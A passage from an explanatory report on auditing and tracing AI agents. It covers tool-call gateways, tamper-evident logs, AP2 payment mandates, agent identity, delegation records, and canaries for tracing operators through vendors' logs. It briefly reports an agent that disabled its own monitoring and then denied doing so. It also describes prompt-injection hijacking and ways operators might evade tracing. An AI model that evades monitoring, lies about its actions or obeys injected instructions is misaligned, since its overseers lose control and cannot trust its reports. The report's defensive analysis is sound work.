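Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks in seven categories, based on earlier agent-security benchmarks and on techniques documented by OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software vulnerabilities. Aegis stopped all 48 before execution. Of 500 harmless calls of the kind a business might make, it wrongly flagged six (1.2%), all database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically needs between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

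The delay is the most convincing of these results, although the group measured it on a local installation and did not include the time a reviewer takes. The perfect score against attacks is less informative because the group picked known techniques, which are what its patterns look for. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a system that misses about 6% of real attacks would have had a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. Real attackers can also read the open-source patterns and design attacks that avoid them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

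A curated set of attacks also leaves out harm that doesn't look like an attack. If the office agent emails one customer's negotiated prices to a competitor, the text contains no card number or malicious command. Aegis would flag the recipient's address as personal data, but it would also flag the address in any legitimate email. The operator could write a rule about recipients, but only if they anticipated the problem.

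The false-alarm rate depends on which calls an agent makes, and it might be higher than 1.2% for an agent that queries databases all day. At 1.2%, a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would get about 120 false alarms, and a reviewer who sees that many may start approving without reading.

None of the three tests examined the record. Nobody altered an entry to see whether verification caught the change, or counted calls that reached a tool without passing the gateway. The steps listed in the delay measurement also omit hashing and signing, though hashing at the speed reported in *Governed MCP* would add almost no delay. These results support Nian and colleagues' argument that a checkpoint of this kind is fast enough to use, but they rely on its design for the quality of the evidence it leaves.

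They also wanted to show that existing agents lack such evidence, so they used a scanner that reads code and configuration files without running the agent. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which follows data through a function to check, for instance, whether text from the model can reach a command that executes it. The scanner also looks for exposed passwords and excessive permissions.

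This scanner produced the 617 findings in six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It classified 269 findings as critical, and about 64% of the total concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that auditability requires security, because a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions.

A security flaw in a tool does not necessarily mean a gap in its records. A tool that runs any command the model supplies is dangerous, but a separate logger can still preserve the command word for word. Another tool might check every input and log nothing. The scan counted possible security flaws, and nobody inspected the logs that these projects produce. It is also unclear how many of the findings are real. On a test set that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws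 and raised six false alarms, but nobody has a list of the true flaws in the six projects. Nian and colleagues describe the findings as proxy evidence and say that predicting gaps in a system's records directly from its code remains an open problem.

### When one field is missing

Suppose the employer in the office case adopts a new rule: if an email contains customer data, someone other than the employee who requested it must approve it. To apply this rule $\pi$, an auditor needs three fields,

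$$F_\pi = \{\text{data type},\ \text{requester},\ \text{approver}\}.$$

The log stores the tool, the arguments, the time, the type of data, the requester and the word "approved", but not the approver's name. The auditor cannot tell whether the employee approved her own email, and so cannot decide whether anyone broke the rule.

Nian and colleagues prove this undecidability, and adding more entries in the same format will not resolve it. The same gap makes it impossible to determine compliance with any other rule that depends on who approved an action, such as a requirement that reviewers have completed privacy training or a limit on how many emails one person may approve in an hour.

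Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", since it follows almost directly from their definition of a required field. That definition is also slightly too strict. If the log shows that an email with customer data went out with no approval at all, the auditor can find a violation without knowing anyone's name. But in the usual disputed case, the log shows an approval, and the auditor can't tell whether there was a violation without the approver's name. It would help a company to write its rules first and work out from them which fields to log. Yuan and colleagues say that Aegis stores "review metadata" but don't say whether this includes the reviewer's identity.

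Tool calls leave out some of the information an investigator needs. Aegis can record that the office agent read the customer database, but not who decided to connect the two or whether a manager waived the usual review. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to include such decisions. It records technical events, such as a change to the model's instructions, and staff add approvals, waivers and formal statements of compliance. Each of these entries gives the person responsible, the reason, what the decision applies to and any conditions.

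In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live then, what instructions it had and who had approved them. In many companies this information is scattered across email threads, configuration files and software logs. With the audit trail, investigators could look up all of it for the relevant date, though they would still have to interview staff to find out why the customer got that advice.

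The design also records who assessed an incident, what evidence they consulted and what they decided. Such an entry would have been valuable for OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym run continue. However, staff have to write these entries, and a person who suspects a mistake has little reason to be candid. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version but have not tested whether people in a real organisation would use it properly. Their trail follows a model through training, deployment and monitoring but has no event types for an agent's individual tool calls, so a company would need both this trail and a record of tool calls.

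### True entries, false entries and missing ones

A chain can pass verification and still contain false statements. For example, an intruder who takes over the gateway can sign an approval that was never given. Aegis treats the model as untrusted, but it treats its own gateway and the code that intercepts the calls as trusted. An "allow" entry also shows only that the gateway let the email through, so checking whether it arrived requires the mail server's log.

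Incomplete records are harder to notice. *aiAuthZ* numbers its entries, so an auditor can spot a gap where someone has deleted one, but a call that never reached the recorder leaves no gap. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the software it monitors. If the office agent is allowed to run scripts, Aegis would record the command that starts a script, but the script could then send ten emails and the log would show only the one approved command.

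One response is to record at a lower level. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes another system named AEGIS, built for shared supercomputers, that records agents' requests to the operating system. A script has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so these actions are recorded even if the agent never mentioned them. A central verifier keeps the tamper-evident log. The drawback is that an auditor gets a long list of opened files and connections and has to work out which of them amounted to sending an email. Combining this log with the record of tool calls would help, and so would comparing both with the mail provider's records.

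Ojewale and colleagues point out that even a true and complete log shows the order of events, not their causes. The office agent read the customer records at 14:02 and sent the email at 14:05, but the confidential data in the email might have come from an attachment the employee supplied.

An agent's own account of its actions can be false. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then told its user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Aegis does not rely on the agent's account because it records the call itself, which shows what the agent tried to do. False statements can still enter the log as part of a call. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack gave a malicious code change an innocuous description. An accurate record of that call would contain both the code and the description,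 so an auditor would have to read the code to see that it was malicious.

### Private data in a log that nobody can edit

The entry for the held email contains the Social Security number that the reviewer is supposed to protect. Yuan and colleagues include code that replaces such numbers with a label for their type, which would let an auditor see that the email contained a Social Security number but not whose it was. The label isn't enough to settle a dispute about which customers the company has to notify.

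Privacy law often requires a company to delete personal data, but deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its hash chain. *aiAuthZ* addresses this by storing the sensitive content in encrypted form and having the chain cover a hash of that content instead of the encrypted data. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can still see that a decision took place and what it was.

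A hash can reveal short, predictable data, however. There are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all to see which one matches. A designer can prevent this by hashing the data together with a long random value, then erasing that value when the data is erased. Erasure also puts a time limit on investigations. A complaint made the next day would be easy to investigate, but a customer who discovers identity theft three years later might find only proof that the company approved an email it can no longer produce.

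Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company protect trade secrets by keeping an entry's content private and publishing a signed reference to it, with a hash and a few harmless details. A vendor could do this for transcripts it refuses to release. If a court later obtained them, it could use the hash to check that they were the same transcripts. Until then, outsiders would know the transcripts existed but couldn't judge them, and the vendor would still decide who saw them.

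Employees also have reason to worry about audit logs. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers, and recommend limiting access to them and recording each inspection. The log could help the employee who approved the office email, since it might show that this was her fortieth approval of the afternoon and that she had eight seconds to read it, but her employer could use the same entries to measure how fast she works.

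## Signed authority: agent identifiers, delegation credentials and payment mandates

An agent's operator normally keeps the agent's log, and a shop or bank dealing with the agent cannot see it. The shop still has to decide on the spot whether to accept an order from software acting for a customer it has never met. To help it decide, the shop can check a *delegation credential*, which is a signed statement that a principal has allowed an agent to do certain things within set limits. The agent presents the credential when it acts, and in a later dispute the credential is evidence of what the principal authorised.

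The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is one of the most detailed schemes of this kind. The current version, 0.2, came out in April 2026 and added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google released it while donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that now develops the protocol (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

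### Two mandates, each in two stages

AP2 calls its credentials *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be *open*, setting limits for a purchase nobody has chosen yet, or *closed*, referring to one purchase at a final price.

If the user is going to be away, the agent first drafts the limits. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The resulting open mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds something suitable, the shop sends it a signed checkout listing the goods and the price. The agent then signs closed mandates that contain a hash of that checkout, which ties the payment to those goods.

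Next, a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment mandates with each other and releases a payment token. The shop compares the checkout mandates and passes the token to its payment processor, which makes its own check. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires ordinary code to do all these checks, even at a company that uses agents for everything else.

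| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable products and shops | The user, or the agent's operator for the user | The shop |
| Open payment | Limits on price, payee and payment method | The user, or the agent's operator for the user | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout | One checkout, as signed by the shop | The agent | The shop |
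| Closed payment | The final amount, payee and card, and the hash of the checkout | The agent | The wallet, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

A user who is present sees the final checkout and approves the closed mandates directly, so nobody needs the open ones.

In one version of the scheme, the user has a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, and approves mandates with it. In the other, the agent's operator, the company that provides the agent, shows the user the limits and then signs with its own key. The second version is simpler to set up, but it produces no signature from the user. If she later says that she never approved a purchase, the evidence against her is a statement by the company whose agent made it. An operator's log is weak evidence for the same reason if the operator holds the keys used to sign it.

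### A $140 pair of shoes on a $100 limit

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy running shoes for up to $100, goes to bed, and wakes to find that it has bought a pair for $140. (An almost identical instruction appears as an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.)

If the open payment mandate contains the $100 limit, this should not be possible. The wallet compares the 14,000 cents in the closed mandate with a maximum of 10,000 and has to return an error instead of a token. The shop does not make this comparison because it receives only the checkout mandates, which can restrict the products and the shops but not the price. This prevents the shop from seeing the customer's limit and raising its price to match, but it leaves the price check entirely to the payment companies.

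If the payment went through anyway, the wallet and the processor would have to explain why they accepted an amount that the mandate ruled out, because the user's limit, the agent's request for more and the processor's receipt are all signed. They may have confused the units. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. Two companies that read the field differently would disagree about the user's limit by a factor of a hundred.

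The agent might also have spent the $140 on two $70 pairs in separate orders, each within the limit. AP2 forbids an agent to use an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first, but it relies on the agent's own software to comply. The specification allows wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. A user can set a total budget for repeated purchases, but somebody then has to keep track of it.

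Suppose the user asks vaguely for "running shoes, around a hundred dollars". The agent has to turn this into limits, and it might propose a maximum of $150, or no maximum at all, since the price constraint is optional. If she approves that on the screen, a $140 pair is within the agent's authority. The mandates prove what she approved but not what she asked for, because AP2 does not cover her earlier conversation with the agent. To show that she had asked for shoes around a hundred dollars, she would need the operator's log of that conversation.

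"Running shoes" is also harder to express than a price. AP2's standard product constraint is a list of exact product numbers, so the agent has to choose the candidates in advance, and the user approves a list she may not be able to judge. A shop that is unsure it can meet the request may make her come back and confirm.

If the shop's page misled the agent by advertising the shoes at $95 when the checkout charged $140, a $100 limit would still block the payment. A $150 limit would not block it, even if the page had falsely described the shoes as reduced from $220. The shop signed the checkout, so it can't easily deny the product or the price. But the false discount may appear only on the page, and then the user needs a copy of the page as the agent read it. Ezell and colleagues include the outside information an agent received in their list of evidence for investigators, but AP2 does not require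 anyone to keep it.

The last possibility is that someone hijacked the agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this at present, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the agent is hijacked after the user has signed, a correctly working wallet will still block a $140 payment, but the agent can buy the worst pair on the list at the highest permitted price. An agent hijacked earlier can do more damage because it drafts the limits. It might propose a $150 limit and an attacker's shop, and the only protection then is that the user reads the screen before she touches the sensor.

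In either case the agent's signature on the closed mandates is valid, and it looks the same whether the agent was hijacked, made a mistake or sensibly followed a vague instruction. *ADRP*, a proposed protocol for settling disputes between agents, points out more generally that proof of what an agent did does not show that it did what the principal wanted. Payment networks' rules and the law determine who should bear the loss, and AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence for that decision.

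Anyone using the mandates as evidence also has to obtain them. The shop or the agent should have the checkout mandate, and the payment companies should have the payment mandate. The shared hash shows that the two belong together, but the specification does not cover how long anyone must keep them or how to request them. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has drafted a framework that could help. It would let companies register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after a payment, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

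### From a key to a name

An AP2 mandate identifies the agent only by its public key. An investigator can tell that the holder of a certain key signed for the $140 shoes, but not which model the agent used. The open mandates also identify the company operating the agent if that company signed them for the user, but they need not if the user approved them with her own credential. AP2 is designed to limit what an agent can do whether or not anyone trusts it, and it leaves other systems to identify agents.

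Tobin South and colleagues describe a more general scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens (small signed files). In the earlier example of the office agent, the company's login system issues the first token when the employee logs in, to identify her. The second identifies the agent and describes such things as its capabilities and limits. The third, the delegation token, refers to the other two and specifies what this agent may do for this employee, and for how long. A mail server that receives all three can check that a real employee authorised this agent to send email, and can refuse a request to delete the mailbox.

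People give agents instructions in ordinary language, which a server can't enforce, so South and colleagues propose translating the instructions into structured permissions that an auditor can read later. The translation can be wrong, and in their scheme, as in AP2, an investigator who suspects an error needs both the original instructions and the resulting permissions.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024), the origin of much of the later work, proposed attaching an identifier to each *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the system available through it. The paper compared this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 but also lead to what is known about all 747s. Its suggested uses included checking a system's safety certification, telling an investigator whom to investigate, and finding someone who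 can shut down a system that has gone wrong.

Those uses call for different information. To find the right log, an investigator needs to know which instance acted. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, so the model's name would not have distinguished them. The model's name and version still matter, because a flaw in the model may affect every other agent that uses it. To find someone who has to answer for the act, the investigator needs to know who operated the agent. A model's name may lead to the operator if only one company has the model, but thousands of people may run the same open-weight model.

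An identifier used for accountability should contain at least a number for the running instance, a verifiable name or pseudonym for the operator, the model and version, and a contact who can stop the agent. The principal's identity can stay in the delegation token, since the same agent may work for several people in a day. None of this helps if the agent presents no identifier, and an agent breaking into a server has no reason to present one.

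NIST, the American standards institute, is still at an early stage with these questions. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments on a possible demonstration project. The centre asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how an agent could prove that it was acting for a particular person. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a wider initiative on standards for agents. The concept paper concentrated on agents that companies run in their own systems, where the company can decide who issues the identifiers, whereas a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent has no such authority to rely on.

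### When one agent hires another

Nian and colleagues wanted a record that leads from whoever carried out an act back to the person who started it. Such a record becomes difficult to keep when agents of several companies are involved. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to record delegation between agents.

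Their example is a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. She wants a refund but doesn't know which of the three agents was at fault. The proposed system would keep four types of record:

- **Interaction records** preserve what the user asked for and approved.
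- **Delegation records** show who passed authority to whom, with what scope and limits.
- **Action records** describe each act at the point where it took effect, such as the airline's booking system.
- **Authorisation transition records** show each change in an agent's permissions, including approvals, expiry and withdrawal.

Each company passes on a shared identifier with the request so that an auditor can later match the records. Suppose the user's request includes a fare limit of $300. If the limit appears in the delegation to the agency's agent but not in that agent's delegation to the airline's agent, the agency's agent dropped it. If it appears in neither, the auditor would examine the user's own agent.

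Authority should never grow along the way. If $A_0$ is what the user permits and $A_k$ is what the $k$-th agent in the chain receives, then

$$A_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0.$$

The chain can break in several places. If the user's agent lends its own token to the agency's agent, the airline sees the first agent's name on something the second did. If the agency's agent books through the agency's own account, the airline has a valid booking from the agency but no sign of the user. Even when every name is recorded, the user's request for a cheap flight can be lost if the delegation grants permission to book flights but has no field for the fare. An auditor would then find that every party had acted within its authority. An intermediary can also break the chain by not passing on the shared identifier, because the design has no central office that matches the records.

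Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the draft's sample records only as illustrations of the format, but the records share one trace identifier, so they can be read as a single run. Read that way, they contain two discrepancies an auditor could catch. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, two minutes before the user's approval raises its permission from reading the calendar to writing in it. At 10:01 the agent gives a second agent permission to send email, which no record shows the first agent to have had. Each record looks unremarkable alone. The action record for the calendar event even lists permission to write, so an auditor who had only that record would have passed it.

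Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own behaviour and an independent service to sign and store the results, because an agent's records about itself are weak evidence to anyone else. They also allow a simpler arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and exchanges records with the agents it deals with, but they acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators. The shared identifier still helps in that case, because comparing an operator's records with the airline's could reveal that the operator had altered its copy.

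This is the second version of the draft, dated 7 September 2026. Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and they submitted it as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted the draft, which will lapse in March 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. The record formats are on a list of possible future work.

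### How far agents use identifiers now

Agents already do a considerable amount of shopping. According to Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Meta reported that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, that purchases averaged over $200, and that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded the app in 40 days. These figures don't show how many purchases came with signed evidence of the user's authority, but probably few did. PYMNTS reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. AP2's code samples use mock payment companies, and its documentation says that purchases fully delegated to agents will come in "the near future".

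The best count of identifiers comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, in which Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven had published stable identifying strings and network addresses, which let a website check that a visitor is the agent it appears to be. The index describes the end of 2025, and the number may have risen since. Even those seven offered much less than Chan and colleagues had proposed, because such a string identifies a product but not the running instance or the person it is working for.

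More recent assessments reach similar conclusions but give no numbers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing elements on which its recommended controls depend. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, described the question of who is behind an agent's transaction as unresolved. FIDO writes such standards and so has an interest in their being seen as necessary, though it would also have an interest in reporting progress.

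### Who sees, who is shut out, who decides

An identifier that lets an investigator trace a harmful act also lets other people trace harmless ones. If an agent uses the same identifier to buy medicine, book a hotel and write to a lawyer, anyone who can combine the three sets of records learns a lot about its user. The shared identifier in the IETF draft is meant to connect records across companies. This helps when investigating the wrong flight booking, but users would not want advertisers to connect their records the same way.

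The usual reply is to disclose only what each transaction needs. In AP2, the payment mandate contains only a hash of the checkout, so the card network does not need to see which shoes the user bought. If the user accepted five shops, the agent reveals only the one it chose, and the wallet or browser that prepares the mandate can add dummy entries to hide how many shops the user accepted. An agent could also use a new key as a pseudonym for each task, so that two shops could not tell that it was acting for the same customer. Investigators could still find the operator if an issuer kept a confidential record of which keys belonged to whom.

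These measures protect the user from the shop and the card network more than from the agent's operator, which sees the conversation, the products and often the payment. They also don't prevent companies from agreeing to share the mandates, because AP2 leaves such agreements outside its scope.

Exclusion is harder to answer. A shop that accepts mandates signed by agents' operators needs a list of operators it trusts, and it has little reason to add a small developer or someone running an open-weight model at home. AP2's other version avoids this by letting a user with a credential from a bank or wallet authorise any agent she likes, so the shop doesn't have to know the agent's operator. But this version excludes people who can't get the credential. PYMNTS reports that EMVCo may also develop "know your agent" checks, and if shops begin to require them, the agent itself might need approval again.

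In both versions, somebody decides whose signature counts. When FIDO launched its other working group on agents, which deals with authentication, the chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and the vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. Most of these companies sell agents, or the login and payment systems that agents will use. Open standards limit their power somewhat, since a competitor can build a compatible wallet without Google's permission. But a public format does not oblige anyone to accept credentials issued in it, and a company on the list of trusted issuers could refuse or withdraw a user's credential without having to give a reason. Pseudonyms add to the issuer's power, because only the issuer can then connect a key with a name. Requiring a court order for this would protect users from casual exposure, but it would also delay investigators.

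## Tracing an agent to its operator through the vendor's logs

Credentials and identifiers help only with agents that present them, and an agent running a scam will not. Suppose an agent has been emailing a retired teacher, posing as her bank, and she goes to the police. She has the messages, but nothing in them reliably identifies the operator. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the vendor has an account name, because the operator makes every call to the model through an account. But the vendor sees only the text that enters and leaves the model, not the teacher's inbox, and it may be serving millions of other sessions at the same time.

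*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron et al., May 2026, later revised) defines agent attribution as a research problem and proposes a way to connect what the victim saw with what the vendor stored. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, would not be enough because at best they show which model wrote the emails, not which account was using it.

### Planting a signal

An authorised body, such as a police force or a registered agency acting for victims, runs the trace. In the teacher's case, an officer takes over her correspondence and at 10:42 sends the agent a reply containing an invented reference, KX-4471-PLUM. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the reference enters the vendor's log next to the account name. The officer then asks the vendor to search sessions active around 10:42 for the reference. If the vendor finds it, the vendor can deal with the operator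 directly, for instance by sending a warning, or give the police the account details where the law allows. The officer may not know which vendor hosts the model, so several vendors may have to search.

Chocron and colleagues call the planted signal a *canary*. A *lexical canary* is an exact string, like the invented reference, which the vendor can find with an ordinary text search. A *semantic canary* is a feature of meaning, style or structure, such as a nervous way of writing or the layout of a web page. The vendor needs a trained classifier to recognise it. A single semantic canary would match too many sessions, so the officer plants $k$ of them, and the vendor reports a session only if it finds at least $m$ of them there.

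Exact strings work for tracing operators who are not hiding, including those who do not know that their agent is misbehaving. An operator who expects a trace might filter what the agent reads, so for these cases the paper recommends signals that the agent needs for its task. For example, a scam agent that misses its target's nervousness will write unconvincing replies, and an agent exploring a server cannot open a file without knowing its name. Because the operator does not know which signals the officer chose, a filter broad enough to reliably remove them would also remove content the agent needs.

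The paper supports this with a calculation. Suppose there are 50 possible signals, the officer plants 25 chosen at random, and the vendor needs to find 18. If the operator's software disables 8 of the 50, the trace fails only if all eight are among the 25 planted. The probability of that is

$$\binom{25}{8}\Big/\binom{50}{8}\approx 0.002.$$

(The paper gives 0.38%, apparently from an approximation.) The calculation assumes that the vendor's classifier recognises every signal that survives. Whether disabling signals harms the agent has to be tested by experiment.

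### What the experiments found

The researchers simulated the whole exchange, including the vendor's side, and used small models as the agents. The table gives their results for semantic canaries. "Tampering" means that a hostile operator's software altered the content before the agent's model read it.

| Setting | Test material | Matches required | Found, no tampering | Found, with tampering | False matches |
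|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication (chat) | 50 conversations in each of 42 scenarios | 7 of 20 | about 100% | over 97% | about 1% |
| Web | 10,000 web pages | 3 of 5 | nearly 100% | 82% | none in about 7,000 pages |
| Cyber (revised paper) | 15 hacking exercises, with 150 unmarked runs to test for false matches | 5 of 7 | 100% | 84% to 97% | 3.8% |

The cyber figures are probably somewhat optimistic because, as the researchers acknowledge, they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed. Forum threads were harder to identify than chats because they contain more text, so unrelated threads matched more signals by chance. The vendor had to require matches on 13 of 20 signals to keep false matches near 1%, and at that threshold it found about 73% of the marked threads.

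The vendor found practically all exact strings in chats without tampering and made practically no false matches, but tampering destroyed many of the strings. Some can also disappear by accident, because web agents often strip a page down before their model reads it. Each string in a page's visible text still survived more than 60% of the time under the harshest of the seven ordinary cleaning methods tested.

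The claim that evasion reduces performance is well supported for exact strings. In the first version's cyber exercises, the agent succeeded in 23 of 45 runs normally, but in only 4 of 45 when software tried to strip out the planted strings. The evidence for semantic canaries is weaker. In the first version, tampering lowered the success rate from 42% to 31%. In the revised version, the success rate without tampering was 46% with no planted signals, 50% with three, and 21% with five. Chance alone seems to change the results by more than the loss the experiments were meant to measure.

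Searching for exact strings should be practical for the vendor, because the work depends on how many sessions were active in the chosen window rather than on the size of the whole log. The researchers timed searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that matching tokens, the form in which vendors already store text, was about twice as fast as matching characters. Semantic canaries require more work because the vendor has to run a classifier over every session in the window and keep the text or the model's internal activations ready for it.

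### How many innocent sessions would match

Suppose an unrelated session matches each signal with probability $p = 0.1$, the matches are independent, and the vendor requires all $k$ signals. Among $N$ sessions, the expected number of false matches is $Np^k$. For a million sessions this gives

$$10^6 \times 0.1^6 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^6 \times 0.1^9 = 0.001,$$

or about one false match with six signals and a thousandth of one with nine.

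Those numbers rise quickly if the vendor allows for lost signals. There are 84 ways to choose six signals from nine, so requiring any six gives about 64 false matches. The revised paper's largest test involved the same trade-off. It used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, with each classifier set to wrongly flag about 0.5% of the unmarked ones. Under the more damaging of two kinds of tampering, the vendor found 92% of marked conversations when it required two of the nine signals, and 47% when it required four. If errors were independent, a million unrelated sessions would produce about 880 false matches with two signals required and fewer than 0.1 with four.

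But errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer who writes anxiously is also more likely to write urgently and to mention a deadline, so a session that matches one signal is more likely to match another. In the cyber results, an unmarked run set off 6.3 of the 28 classifiers on average, or about 22%. If errors were independent, about 0.8% of unmarked runs should have matched five of seven signals, but the measured rate was 3.8%. At that rate, a million sessions would produce 38,000 false matches. A real vendor's log is more varied than 15 hacking exercises, so its false match rate might be lower. The web test found no false matches in 7,000 pages, which is encouraging but still compatible with a rate of around 400 in a million.

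Chocron and colleagues want the vendor to rank the candidates and pass a short list to human reviewers rather than act automatically on a match. If the agent is still replying, the police could also plant a new set of signals the next day and see which candidates match again. Each false match may still lead someone to look through a stranger's conversations, which is a good reason to use a long random string whenever one is likely to work.

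Even a random string can lead to the wrong account if somebody else's AI system reads it. The teacher might paste the exchange into a chatbot to ask whether it is a scam, and the string would then appear in her session. Knowing the exact time helps exclude that session, unless she pasted the exchange within the search window. Timing is harder to control when the police cannot write to the agent directly, because they have to guess which page or file it will read next, put the canary there and set a trigger that records when something reads it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully test this version.

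### Whether the vendor has a log to search

OpenAI says it keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API calls for up to 30 days by default, and that these may include prompts and responses. *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models. That is long enough if the exchange is still live, because the vendor can search within days. It may also be long enough to trace an agent that has stopped sending messages, because any sufficiently long and distinctive passage the agent read can serve as a lexical canary. If the teacher reports the scam in time, the police could use one of her earlier replies as the canary.

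Some customers' content never enters a log that the vendor can read. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its logs, and Anthropic is temporarily offering eligible businesses zero retention on some of its strongest models. Both companies are also moving the data they need for safety monitoring to storage they cannot read. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store this data in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system and a planned option to store the content at OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would see the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.

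These arrangements protect confidential data, but they leave the searchable log with the operator the police are trying to identify. A scammer would probably struggle to get approval for them, but a bank would find it easier. A bank's misconfigured agent is the kind of case in which searching for one exact string ought to work. The automated monitoring could in principle search for a canary and report only whether it found one, but neither company's announcement mentions such a service.

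The protocol also needs an honest vendor that searches properly and does not warn the operator. Chocron and colleagues argue that a vendor caught lying would suffer severe legal and reputational damage. Their argument is plausible for an ordinary customer's agent, but much less reassuring when the vendor runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did in July's intrusion at Hugging Face. The police could test a vendor by running a harmless agent under an ordinary account and checking whether the vendor finds the canary in it.

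### Who may ask, and for what

Tracing could identify a journalist running a research agent as well as a scammer, so Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from registered bodies with proper standing. The vendor would authenticate and log every request, and review it before disclosing a name. The paper does not settle which law would govern this process, and existing rules do not fit the protocol well.

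OpenAI's (2025) policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, requires a warrant or equivalent before its American company discloses the content of a user's conversations to law enforcement. A request must also contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which a canary request cannot supply. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosure unless the law prohibits it, so the police would normally need a court order to keep the trace secret. The policy does not cover private litigants, although the protocol would allow a commercial body to make requests.

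OpenAI has nevertheless identified an unknown user from the text of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses a US investigation of websites carrying child sexual abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and described particular prompts and replies. Investigators obtained a warrant for information on whoever had entered the prompts, and OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet of data. The quoted text served the same purpose as a lexical canary, except that the suspect had volunteered it. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because it concerned one person already under suspicion and used text so specific that a false match was very unlikely.

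Pfefferkorn worries about broader "reverse prompt warrants", with which police would seek the identity of everyone who typed a certain prompt. These would resemble geofence warrants, which American police have used to ask Google for every phone near a crime. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining such location records from a company is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had been reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police had asked for only two hours of data, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), so keeping a search window narrow won't by itself let police go without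 a warrant.

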